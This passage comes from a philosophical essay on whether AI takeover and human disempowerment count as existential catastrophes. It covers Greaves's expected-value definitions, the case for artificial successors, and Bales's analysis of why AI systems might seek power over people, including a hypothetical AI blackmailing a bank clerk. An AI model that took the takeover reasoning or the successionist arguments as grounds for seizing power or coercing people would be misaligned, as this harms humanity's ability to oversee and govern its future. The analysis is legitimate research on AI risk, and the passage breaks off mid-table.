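Bostrom, whose category is wider, explains "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, and doesn't mention consciousness. He classes a world in which machines replace biological intelligence and nobody is conscious as a flawed realization rather than an extinction. Since a flawed realization happens only if humanity reaches technological maturity, the unconscious machines must count as humanity. By Greaves's criterion, which requires sentience, the same event is an extinction. Both agree that it would be a catastrophe, but Bostrom counts almost any capable machine as humanity and makes the value judgment afterwards.

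Ord has a different reason for defining existential catastrophe in terms of humanity. In *The Precipice* he says that other things matter too, including animals, the natural world, any species that might follow ours and any beings on distant planets. He singles out humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and argument, and so can work out what would be best and choose to do it. If we fail, that capacity disappears. He therefore says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to.

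In the invented numerical example above, a group counted because its members had lives worth living. For Ord, a group is part of humanity because its members can steer the future towards what is good, whoever benefits. AI systems that had wonderful lives but could not respond to moral reasons would not be part of humanity in this sense, though their happiness would still be valuable. Machines that felt nothing but acted on moral reasons might be, if moral agency doesn't require feeling.

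This changes what counts as disempowerment. If the AI rulers are moral agents whom we gave rise to, then humanity in Ord's sense still controls its future, even though no human does. If they are not, humanity has lost control to beings who cannot be argued out of a moral mistake. Things might still go well under such rulers, but only if their goals happened to be good from the start.

### Is a misaligned AI system a successor?

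The AI systems in takeover scenarios are usually misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their designers did not intend. At least five things might make such a system our successor: where it came from, whether it can feel, whether it is a moral agent, whether it shares our values, and whether we endorse it.

Originating on Earth is far too weak a criterion for deciding whose future counts. It excludes unrelated aliens, but every AI system built on Earth meets it, including one that turns the galaxy into paperclips (the standard example of a misaligned AI with a worthless goal). We therefore can't use it to decide which AI systems to welcome.

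Sentience matters more, because a being that can feel has interests of its own. But we can owe a being consideration without wanting it to inherit the world, as most people think about dogs. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* draws on the AI researcher Paul Christiano and similarly distinguishes AI systems that deserve moral concern from those that would be good successors. Christiano thinks some unaligned systems might be good successors, but he would still prefer to build aligned ones, because that would give us time to decide whether to hand over the future. If we handed it over first and turned out to be wrong, we could not take it back.

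Ord's test is moral agency, and a misaligned system might fail it even if it is intelligent. Such a system could explain every argument against cruelty and not be moved by any of them. It might be very hard to tell whether a particular system responds to moral reasons or only predicts what people who respond to them would say.

Another test is whether a successor shares our values. Bostrom gives this test some support when he says there is no guarantee that a species that evolved to replace us would have the qualities we have reason to value, because intelligence may be necessary for a desirable future but is not sufficient. A strict version of the test would be unreasonable, because our great-grandchildren will surely reject some of our values, as we have rejected some of our great-grandparents', and they will still be our descendants. A looser version, which requires a successor to care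 about broadly the right sorts of things, would exclude the paperclip maximiser but might admit many other misaligned systems. Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, suspects that people dismiss such systems too quickly because they picture the paperclip maximiser.

Human endorsement is the test that a hostile takeover most clearly fails. The LessWrong post *Unpicking extinction* argues that beings who murdered us would not be worthy successors, even if they were superhumans descended from us, but that it would not be particularly bad for *Homo sapiens* to disappear by gradually turning into something else. Most people probably share this reaction, but it is partly a judgment about what the successors did, and an existential catastrophe can happen without anyone doing wrong. Endorsement is not enough either, since Ord's desired dystopias include worlds in which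 people willingly replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. The comfortable humans might also endorse their rulers because the rulers had raised them to.

Under Bostrom's criterion, nearly any misaligned system able to run a civilisation would count as a successor. Greaves's criterion would include the sentient ones, and Ord's would include those that are moral agents. None of the three requires the system to share our values or have our approval. This seems sensible, because the quality of the future enters their accounts elsewhere. If a writer makes good values a condition of being a successor, a misaligned AI system can never be one, and every takeover by such a system ends humanity's control of its future by definition. The writer may be right that this would be terrible, but has put the reason into the definition of "successor", where readers could easily miss it.

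### Shiller's case for replacement

Some people would welcome artificial successors to humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that these "AI successionist" ideas have gained momentum in recent years. Some supporters explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction but are open to future digital species replacing humanity as we know it.

The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the most careful version of the view in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, so that they could fall in love, feel joy and write novels about self-doubt. He also assumes that we could do this without passing on our failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.

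Shiller adds to these assumptions the moral principle that we ought to make future generations much better off if we can do so without giving up much ourselves, even if different individuals would exist as a result. He argues that most people already accept a similar judgment about climate change. They think it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for our own economic gain, even though many of the people who suffered from it would never have been born if we had chosen otherwise. If it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small benefit to ourselves, Shiller finds it hard to see why we would not be obliged to make it much better when that takes only a small sacrifice.

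Human lives use land, energy and raw materials that could support artificial lives that were better and more numerous. Shiller concludes that once we can design such beings, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial progeny for company. Shiller doesn't propose forcing anyone or encouraging suicide. He says extinction of this kind would be the good and decent thing to do, but leaves open whether it would be a duty.

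Shiller considers the reply that we could improve human beings instead. He thinks it would probably be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that did not evolve to be repaired, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. Another reply is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller answers that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, and that if the species does have value in itself, we could keep a token number of people in small communities. Their situation would closely resemble that of the comfortable humans, except that in Shiller's version humanity arranges it voluntarily.

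The difference matters if anyone wants to use his argument to defend an AI takeover. Shiller's artificial beings have excellent lives because we designed them to. If a system turns out to have goals nobody intended, we cannot assume that we succeeded in giving it a good life, or any inner life at all. His argument can support only the conditional claim that if the beings who replaced us really did live so much better, humanity's loss of its place would not, from an impartial point of view, be an existential catastrophe.

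The most serious objection is that replacing something valuable is different from preserving it. Greaves cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler as someone who could think extinction enormously bad without relying on the total view. Scheffler argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Someone who loves an old town doesn't want the council to demolish it and build a new one, even if the new town would be better in every respect they could list. *Eigenism* (2026) applies a related idea to AI. It rejects the utilitarian case for trading a billion deeply fulfilled humans for a larger population of barely happy AI systems, and asks how the new lives would relate to the pattern of life that already exists. On this view, individuals count for most when they bring something irreplaceable to the community, which billions of interchangeable AI agents would not.

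Shiller would reply by asking what is irreplaceable about us. If artificial beings can have love, humour and philosophy, the only thing they must lack is naturalness, and he considers it ad hoc to make that a chief virtue. He thinks our attachment to our own kind is understandable, but that such attachments also produce well-known biases in favour of one's own sex, race or species. He admits he may have overlooked something, and says sceptics may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. Many readers will be more confident that we should not engineer our own extinction than they are in his principle about future generations.

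### Williams on taking the human side

Bernard Williams argues in *The Human Prejudice* that caring specially about humans need not be a bias. Humans are more important to us, and we don't need to claim that they also matter more from the point of view of the universe, which Williams thinks has no point of view. People who accuse us of prejudice often suppose that we must make that further claim. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first checking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

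Williams ends with a story about aliens that is much like the case of the comfortable humans. The aliens are benevolent, reasonable, and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural autonomy leads to instability, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, and expects the utilitarians to collaborate. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species. He argues that this is a coherent ethical idea that we already use whenever we give people special consideration because they are human.

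One objection is that racists also appeal to loyalty to their own group. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Christopher Grau's defence of Williams, discusses Julian Savulescu's complaints that Williams underestimates how similar racism is to favouring humans and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Williams argues that racists who had to justify themselves to others fell back on false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they oppressed, whereas "it's a human being" doesn't depend on any such claim. He also argues that the only question between us and other animals is how we should treat them, because they cannot ask us for a justification or offer one. A white man who thought this was the only question between him and women or people of colour would already be prejudiced.

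This last part of the reply doesn't carry over to AI systems that can argue with us. Williams recognises the problem with the aliens, who raise what he calls an altogether new sort of question. Thinking only about how we should treat them would be a serious mistake. So his comparison with animals cannot show that it is fair to put humans first when the other side has arguments too. Loyalty to humans remains an attitude that some can intelligibly hold and others can intelligibly criticise.

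Williams asks the critics to suppose the aliens concluded that our prejudices were incurable and that this part of the universe would be better without us. Collaborators who accepted only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree, and they could not be sure that any hesitation wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams takes this as a reason to distrust attempts to justify humanity by some higher standard. Shiller would presumably say that the collaborators had accepted the conclusion their argument supported.

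If Williams is right, an evaluative definition of existential catastrophe can legitimately use "bad" to mean "bad from the human point of view", and the good lives of the AI rulers are not enough to rule out a catastrophe. But this doesn't show that losing power would be nearly as bad for us as extinction, because a resister who is loyal to humans could still think that the comfortable humans have fared rather well.

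### What humans would lose

The human-centred reasons for fearing extinction apply unevenly to disempowerment. Scheffler lists things that would disappear with the human race, including beautiful singing, intimate friendship, family celebrations and hilarious jokes. The comfortable humans keep all of these. Scheffler also argues that much of what we do matters to us partly because we expect other people to live on after we die, which the comfortable humans can also expect.

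Even if humans do die out, this second argument may not require human successors. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher suggests that artificial beings could provide the "collective afterlife" that gives our lives more meaning. He has in mind beings with a mixture of human-like and non-human-like qualities, which we would create as offspring. It is much less clear that AI systems with no interest in anything we had done could provide such an afterlife.

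Bostrom quotes another view, from the philosopher Robert Adams, that fits the loss of self-government better. Adams suggests that we are committed to the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, which includes the search for knowledge, the development of artistic traditions and the hope of a more just and peaceful society. He stresses continuity, so the shape of human history matters as well as how well people live at any particular time. If AI systems took over the work of making society more just, they might achieve everything Adams hopes for, but people would no longer be carrying out that part of the project. On this view, the comfortable humans have lost something important that isn't part of their welfare. They have lost only some of their role in the project, however, since they can still paint, study and bring up children.

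In *Why prevent human extinction?*, James Fanciullo argues against the view that our reasons to prevent extinction come partly from the value of humanity itself, and not only from the welfare of future lives. If he is right, anyone who wants to put humans first will have to rely on loyalty, as Williams does, rather than claim that a world is better simply because it has humans in it.

In practice, we might not have to choose between humans and everyone else. Olle Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) recalls a compromise that Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence*. Suppose that, on a theory that values only pleasure, the best outcome would be to convert the whole universe into whatever produces the most pleasure, which would mean the end of humanity. Bostrom suggests that we could keep one galaxy for ourselves and leave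 a hundred billion for maximising pleasure. Almost no value would be lost from an impartial standpoint, and humans would have vastly more than they have now. But in Bostrom's version, people choose the terms before they build the superintelligence. After a takeover, humans would get only what the AI systems chose to leave them.

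## Choosing how to measure the loss

After settling whose future counts, anyone using an evaluative definition still has to measure how much of that future an event destroys. They can measure how much value actually disappears, how far the expected value falls, or how good the future could still be. All three measures give the same answer for an asteroid that kills everybody, but they can differ for an AI takeover that people survive, because a takeover may leave some chance that things turn out well.

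### Value actually lost

On the simplest value-based definition Greaves considers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large share of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value as the difference between how good things will be and how good they would be if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This leaves out value that has nothing to do with humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet, but includes humanity's effects on other animals. Because the measure is a difference, it doesn't depend on where we set zero on the scale.

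Nobody can be certain that an event meets this definition when it happens. If AI systems seized power and seemed sure to keep it forever, but broke down after thirty years and humanity recovered, there would have been no existential catastrophe. This uncertainty causes little trouble in practice, because risk is about what might happen. If takeovers of a certain kind would probably destroy most of the future's value, preventing them reduces existential risk, even though we can't know how any particular one would end.

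A stranger consequence is that trivial acts can count as existential catastrophes. Somebody might help a pedestrian across the road, causing a small delay that affects who meets whom and which children are born. If one of those children founds a permanent global dictatorship a century later, then helping the pedestrian was an existential catastrophe by this definition. Greaves finds this a little odd but perhaps harmless. It gives nobody a reason not to help pedestrians, since for all anyone could have known, not helping might have been the catastrophe instead.

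We could try to exclude the road crossing by counting only the harm that is part of the event. This would count the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami but not the dictatorship in the road crossing case. But it would also exclude the standard examples of existential catastrophe, because most of the value lost through an extinction or a takeover is lost over the ages that follow. In the case of the comfortable humans, the day of the takeover might be uneventful.

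A better fix is to require that the event lead to the loss predictably, or at least in a way that does not depend on tiny details of the circumstances. The definition then depends on what people could have expected at the time, and Greaves suggests that it may be more natural to define existential catastrophe by expected value from the start.

### Expected value lost

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had already proposed a definition of this kind in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. It covers any event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world.

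Greaves adds that the loss must be measured as a fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, because thriving aliens elsewhere wouldn't make our extinction a smaller loss. If the aliens' lives were worth 900 and our future were worth 100, our extinction would destroy only 10% of the total value, but all the value of our future.

Her test compares the event with extinction. An event qualifies if it lowers expected value by more than a certain large fraction of the amount by which immediate, painless extinction would lower it. In symbols, event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

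$$E[V] - E[V \mid C] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E[V \mid X])$$

Here $E[V]$ is the expected value of the future before we take the event into account, $E[V \mid C]$ is its expected value given the event, $X$ is immediate, painless extinction, and $\alpha$ is the large fraction. The part in round brackets is the extinction benchmark. If ordinary prospects are worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the benchmark is 100, and an event that leaves prospects worth 30 causes a loss of 70% of the benchmark. The loss can exceed 100% because some futures are worse than extinction.

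Greaves suggests that $\alpha$ might be 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't try to be more exact, because the concept of existential catastrophe is similarly vague. Ord's requirement that an event destroy almost all of our potential seems closer to 90% than to 50%.

Extinction counts as an existential catastrophe at any threshold because it destroys the whole benchmark, but whether disempowerment counts can depend on the threshold. In the earlier example, a takeover cut the chance of an excellent future from 50% to 5%, and expected value fell from 60 to 24, a loss of 60%. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe if $\alpha$ is 50% but not if it is 90%, so people who agree on every probability and value in the example could still disagree about whether it is one.

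*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* objects to this vagueness about how much welfare has to be lost. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) asks why only drastic losses should matter. In its example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would make the future 5% worse by reducing diversity and locking in more authoritarian control. If an undamaged future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Somebody who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would still choose the government.

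The exact threshold would hardly matter if nearly all likely futures were either very good or close to worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom acknowledging that the concept of existential risk is most useful when futures are split this sharply. The paper argues that they probably aren't, partly because groups with different values might divide up the resources of space, and some would use their share much better than others. An AI takeover could end in such a division and destroy, say, two-thirds of the future's expected value. Under a 90% threshold, this would not be an existential catastrophe, but it would still be one of the worst things that could happen.

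### What an event causes and what it reveals

The phrase "given $C$" in the formula could mean "if we learned that $C$ had happened" or "if $C$ were to happen". Greaves explains the difference with a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner core knows this until one day everybody finds out.

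It seems natural to say that the takeover was the existential catastrophe and that the discovery merely informed people of it. Whether the formula gives this result depends on how we read "given". Suppose that, before the discovery, the evidence suggests a 90% chance that people can overthrow the regime and a 10% chance that it is permanent. The future would be worth 80 if they can overthrow it and 2 if it is permanent, so the expected value is $0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 2 = 72.2$. If people learn that the regime is permanent, this falls to 2. On the first reading, the discovery therefore destroys 97% of the expected value and is itself an existential catastrophe.

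On the second reading, we ask what the discovery would cause. Finding a document about the regime's technology doesn't make the regime stronger. If the regime was weak before, it would still be weak, and the document would be misleading. The chance that the regime is permanent therefore stays at 10% and expected value stays at 72.2, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

Greaves prefers this causal reading, technically called counterfactual imaging, though not very strongly. We move the probability of each possible world in which the discovery doesn't happen to the worlds that would result if it did, without changing the past to explain the discovery. The first reading is ordinary conditional probability. Philosophers draw the same distinction in Newcomb's problem, where a person's choice is evidence that money is already in a box but doesn't cause it to be there.

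The distinction matters for an AI takeover that nobody notices. Suppose people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, assuming they can always take back control, and learn decades later that they can't. On the causal reading, the catastrophe happened when the arrangement became irreversible rather than when people discovered it.

Greaves uses evidential probabilities, meaning those that the available evidence supports, whether or not anybody believes them. If the definition used people's actual beliefs instead, a bad day that made somebody pessimistic about the future could count as an existential catastrophe. One difficulty is that the evidence soon includes the event itself. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everybody knew it, the probabilities in 2023 would already reflect it, so the takeover would no longer lower them. To say that the takeover *was* an existential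 catastrophe, we then have to use the probabilities from before it happened.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities instead. Greaves develops this option using the kind of chance we talk about in ordinary descriptions of the world, as when President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". An existential catastrophe would then be a large fall in expected value as these chances change over time. This definition handles Secret Lock-in well, because finding out about the lock-in doesn't change the chance of escape. But the chance of an event may depend on whether we describe the world in terms of biology, psychology or politics, and it isn't obvious which description to use. Greaves mildly prefers evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication.

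Whichever probabilities we use, the size of the loss depends on how we describe $C$. "Permanent human disempowerment" means that humans never regain control, while "AI takeover" leaves open whether they do. Suppose that permanent disempowerment would be worth 2, that ordinary prospects are worth 100, and that humans have an even chance of fully recovering from a takeover. The expected value given a takeover is then 51, a loss of 49%, whereas the loss given permanent disempowerment is 98%. A writer who claims that AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe therefore has to say how likely the takeover is to last.

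### Potential as a quantity

Most definitions, including Bostrom's and Ord's, refer to potential instead of expected value. If we read "potential" as how good the future could be, we still have to decide which of the possible futures to use. Greaves considers three answers.

Potential might be defined as the value of the best future that remains possible. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that drastically lowers that value. Potential can fall, since skipping a party might make it impossible to spend your life with the soulmate you would have met there. It can never rise, because a future that was impossible earlier can't become possible later.

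One problem is that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after human extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back in place. Counting only realistic possibilities would bring us back to weighing probabilities, because a realistic possibility is one that is probable enough.

Another case, Dictatorship with Narrow Escape Hatch, doesn't depend on exotic physics. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. Greaves gives no values, so suppose that ordinary prospects are worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and the dictatorship is worth 2 if it lasts. If people overthrow it, they get back to 100. The expected value after the takeover is

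$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 2 = 2.98$$

The takeover has destroyed about 97% of the expected value, but the best possible future is still worth 100. If we measure potential by the best case, humanity has lost nothing. The same would probably be true of most AI takeovers, since there is nearly always some chance, however small, that the AI systems will give power back.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use a similar example to criticize Bostrom's 2013 definition, which doesn't settle whether such a regime is an existential catastrophe. We have the same reasons to avoid the regime as to avoid other existential catastrophes, so it would be odd not to count it as one. But if humanity later escaped, the loss would not have been permanent, so it would also be odd to count it. They conclude that potential is not all-or-nothing.

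We could therefore measure potential by expected value. This deals with the escape hatch, but Greaves points out that defining existential catastrophe by potential is then equivalent to defining it by expected value. She thinks "expected value" is the less confusing term.

The remaining possibility, which Ord mentions in a note, is that potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this definition because many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to follow that course. For example, a dictatorship could last for ever because nobody can organise mass disobedience, even though it would collapse if everybody refused to obey on the same morning. The best course is for everybody to refuse, so under this definition humanity's potential would be intact.

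Her objection shows that this can't be the only measure of loss, but the idea does capture something about disempowerment that expected value leaves out. Suppose that human government would probably be full of mistakes, so that its expected value is only 40, though it would be worth 100 if people always chose well. AI systems then take over permanently and produce a future worth 40 whatever humans do. Expected value hasn't changed. The value of humanity's best course has fallen from 100 to 40, because choosing well no longer achieves anything. Somebody who thinks the comfortable humans have lost the chance to do better, whether or not they would have taken it, may have this kind of loss in mind. (If the AI rulers are moral agents and belong to "humanity" in Ord's sense, then the best course includes what *they* could do, and there may be no loss.)

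### Escapes and repeated losses

If people do escape, expected value rises from 2.98 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this kind of event an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". The takeover was still an existential catastrophe because it destroyed most of the expected value at the time, even though the escape later restored it.

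Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as requiring a gain in expected value comparable to or greater than the existing expected value of humanity's future. The origin of life was probably one, since it may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future, and she lists "friendly" advanced AI among the possible future examples. Her definition doesn't require humans to stay in control. If human government had an expected value of 40 and permanent rule by AI systems had one of 90, the gain of 50 would make the change an existential eucatastrophe, even though it permanently disempowered humanity.

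Things could also get worse after a takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if humanity enters a dictatorship with a slight chance of escape and later loses that chance, it suffers two existential catastrophes, because the second event destroys most of the value that was left. But the second event doesn't always destroy that much. In the example above, losing the 1% chance of escape lowers expected value from 2.98 to 2, a loss of only a third. If the chance of escape had been 10%, losing it would have lowered expected value from 11.8 to 2, a loss of 83%, which would count as an existential catastrophe with $\alpha$ at 50%. Even then, the second catastrophe would have destroyed far less than the first, which took expected value from 100 to 11.8. Two existential catastrophes can differ enormously in how much they destroy because the test measures only the share of remaining value lost.

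Gradual disempowerment creates the opposite difficulty. Suppose that humanity gives up control in thirty steps, each of which destroys a tenth of the remaining expected value. About 4% is left at the end, but no single step comes close to qualifying as an existential catastrophe. We can solve this by treating the whole process as one event. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* supports this, arguing that an existential catastrophe can be slow and need not look catastrophic to anyone at the time. Ord dates catastrophes with delayed effects to the point of no return, but a loss spread evenly over thirty steps may not have an obvious one.

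### When people already expect a takeover

A loss of expected value is a loss compared with what people expected beforehand. Whether a takeover qualifies as an existential catastrophe can therefore depend on how likely it was. In the table, a future without a takeover is worth 100, one with a takeover is worth 5, and extinction is worth 0.

| Chance of takeover beforehand | Expected value beforehand | Share lost if it happens |
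|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5 | 94% |
| 50% | 52.5 | 90% |
| 95% | 9.75 | 49% |
| 99% | 5.95 | 16% |

An optimist who thinks AI takeover is unlikely can call it an existential catastrophe, but a pessimist who thinks it is nearly certain can't, even though they agree on how bad it would be. Greaves accepts that if a bad outcome is already close to certain, it is more or less the status quo, and avoiding it would be an existential eucatastrophe. This usage may be consistent, but it would surprise the pessimists, who tend to be the people most inclined to call AI takeover an existential catastrophe.

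One repair would be to compare the future given a takeover with the future given *no* takeover, instead of with the average of the two. The loss would then be 95% in every row. This departs from the formula, but it seems closer to what people mean when they ask how bad a takeover would be.

### Permanence

Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, in this century, creates more people than we would expect to live in total after 2200, and tortures them throughout their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal. With enough victims, this would lower expected value by as much as extinction would.

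The case is unrealistic, and the existential catastrophes that people worry about would make things worse for the whole of humanity's future. Greaves focuses on those catastrophes by adding a condition to her preferred definition, which becomes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

In one sense the sadist's victims suffer a permanent loss too, since nothing that happens later can undo their suffering. We can avoid this reading by calling a loss permanent only if, for every later date, a large fraction of the value from that date onwards is gone. In the sadist's case, nothing is missing from 2200 onwards, so the loss isn't permanent. We also have to apply the condition to what we can expect when the event happens. If we used the actual outcome instead, an escape through the narrow hatch would mean that the takeover had never been an existential catastrophe.

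The loss of value has to be permanent here, but the loss of control does not. If AI systems took over for good, treated people appallingly for a century and then ran a splendid civilisation for millions of years, human disempowerment would be permanent but most of the loss of value would not. If AI systems instead ruled for only fifty years but used up resources that humanity needed to recover, the disempowerment would be temporary and the loss of value permanent.

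*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that we don't need a separate category for permanent or unrecoverable states. Ord expects dystopias to end eventually, with humanity more likely to collapse or die out than to recover, so nearly all the value they destroy is lost through premature extinction. And if "unrecoverable" only means that recovery is improbable, our current state may already qualify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a regime of the kind Ord expects, which lasts thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. They count the takeover as the existential catastrophe, because after that it was only a matter of time before something killed everyone.

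The argument is weaker against a regime that lasts as long as the universe allows, as rule by AI systems might. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places, and check that their goals haven't changed. The comfortable humans might live under such a regime without ever dying out, and then we couldn't explain their loss as delayed extinction.

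### The trap in the extinction benchmark

The formula compares each event with $X$, the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. As long as AI systems depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips, killing every human would presumably end our whole civilisation, AI systems included. Once AI systems no longer need people, it matters greatly whether $X$ removes only humans or the AI systems as well. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that human-originating civilisation would survive even if AI drove humanity extinct.

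Suppose that ordinary prospects are worth 100, that AI systems would still produce a future worth 70 if all humans died tomorrow, and that a takeover that left humans alive would produce a future worth 80.

| What $X$ removes | Value left after $X$ | Benchmark | Share destroyed by the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 70 | 30 | 67% |
| Humans and AI systems | 0 | 100 | 20% |

The loss from the takeover is 20 in both rows. In the first row it is an existential catastrophe if $\alpha$ is 50%, but only because human extinction is much less serious there. The better AI systems would do after our extinction, the smaller the benchmark becomes, and the more easily a modest loss counts as existential.

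If AI systems would do better without us, the test fails. Suppose that their future would be worth 110. The benchmark is then $100 - 110 = -10$. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than half of $-10$, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves doesn't intend the test for such cases. She assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that anyone who rejects this assumption would need a different benchmark.

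Her reading of "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent sentient life avoids most of the problem, because $X$ then removes sentient AI systems along with humans. But $X$ doesn't remove non-sentient AI systems, which might create enormous numbers of happy beings. To be safe, we could stipulate that $X$ removes everything on Earth that could continue civilisation.

Someone who cares only about the human future can let $X$ remove only humans, as long as $V$ also excludes the lives of AI systems. Whatever AI systems did after humans were gone would then add nothing to $E[V \mid X]$, so the benchmark would not shrink. The problem arises when someone counts AI lives in $V$ but removes only humans in $X$.

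## Specifying what kind of disempowerment is meant

How much value a takeover would destroy depends on what it would do to people, and the word "disempowerment" leaves most of that unspecified. A prime minister who loses an election and a person who can no longer leave the house without a guard's permission have both lost power, but few people would think the two losses equally bad.

Some researchers also use "disempowerment" for something much smaller than a takeover. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines people's conversations with AI assistants, calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their picture of reality is distorted or their value judgments and actions are inauthentic. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. If a chatbot misled them about the project, they would be disempowered in this sense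 even if they had the deciding vote. The definition concerns what actually happens to the person, regardless of what they are capable of. The comfortable humans, by contrast, could understand their situation perfectly and judge it for themselves but still be unable to change it.

### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales distinguishes three things that an AI takeover might do to people:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over them.
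- **Incapacitation:** They lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, which takes food and shelter, other people, and something meaningful to do.
- **Disenfranchisement:** Humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Power over somebody is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, and it isn't always illegitimate. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for their benefit. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it plausibly matters whether its holders could use it against people's interests, or without taking those interests into account.

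Each form can occur without the others. If an AI system steals a bank clerk's private messages and threatens to publish them unless she approves a transfer every Friday, it dominates her. But she still has her home and friends, and humans still run the country. If AI-run companies buy all the water in a farming valley, and this leaves the farmers unable to make a living or afford to move, the farmers are incapacitated, even though nobody gives them orders and human governments still decide national policy.

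Bales illustrates disenfranchisement alone with a case much like Nesov's, in which humans run a flourishing society on Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The systems might leave Earth to humans because they have some minimal concern for human autonomy, or because humans have such destructive weapons that taking Earth isn't worth the risk. Humans would have no say in nearly everything the AI civilisation did.

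The comfortable humans are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. It is harder to say whether AI systems dominate them. Bales discusses two views he finds in the philosopher Amy Allen's work. On the first, power over people is domination unless the holder uses it in order to benefit them. On the second, it isn't domination if it actually benefits them, whatever the holder's motive. If the AI rulers keep humans healthy only because this suits their own plans, they dominate humans on the first view but not on the second. Bales thinks this sort of power is domination, although the benefits may outweigh the harm.

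The words "illegitimate" and "flourishing" are evaluative, so a definition of existential catastrophe in terms of domination or incapacitation can't be purely descriptive. Disenfranchisement is a better candidate, because how much influence humans have over civilisation is largely a question of fact.

### Why AI systems can gain power without people losing it

"Power" can mean *power-to*, the capacity to do a wide range of things, or *power-over*, the ability to control what others do. Bales shows that people use both senses when they argue that humans must lose power if AI systems gain it, since whenever one party gains power, another loses it.

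A person can gain power-to without taking it from anyone. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer and grows rich, she can do more than before, and so can the patients she cured. Even power-over doesn't always have a loser, as the example of the coach shows. Of the three, only domination always has a loser, because it requires someone to be dominated.

People usually expect AI systems to seek power because money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. This is a reason to expect them to seek power-to, which they could acquire without anyone losing anything. It therefore does not follow that they would disempower humans.

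Bales considers two ways to repair it. The first is to show that AI systems would want power over people, either because human labour is useful to them or because humans might switch them off or build a rival. This depends on further assumptions.

One assumption is that the AI systems are strong enough to control humanity but not so strong that they have little reason to. Very strong systems might not try, since they could do the work better themselves and we would pose little threat to them. If capabilities improve gradually, AI systems should at some point pass through the range in between, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. But this range may not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be too strong to gain much by it.

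The argument is also simplest if force works better than trade. Countries sometimes go to war to get what another country produces, but buying it is often cheaper and safer. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, and those people would have their own AI systems to help them. A system that traded instead might still use its economic position to control people, but anyone making the argument would have to explain how.

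How much people lose also depends on whether AI systems have broadly scoped goals, meaning goals that cover long periods and large scales. A stock-trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might seek control of everything that could help it do so, and might treat even minor human interference as a threat. If the system aims only to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade, who runs civilisation would matter little to its goal.

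The other way to repair the argument is to show that AI systems would harm people by acquiring or using resources. They might take land, energy and raw materials that people need, regardless of what people do. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because it could happen even if humans were neither useful nor dangerous. It is most plausible if the systems have broad goals, but many systems with modest goals could together have the same effect, even if each used few resources.

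| Form | What has to be true if AI systems seek power over people | What has to be true if they seek resources |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Capabilities fall in the middle range, and force works better than trade (unless trade can itself be a form of domination) | They use the resources to control people |
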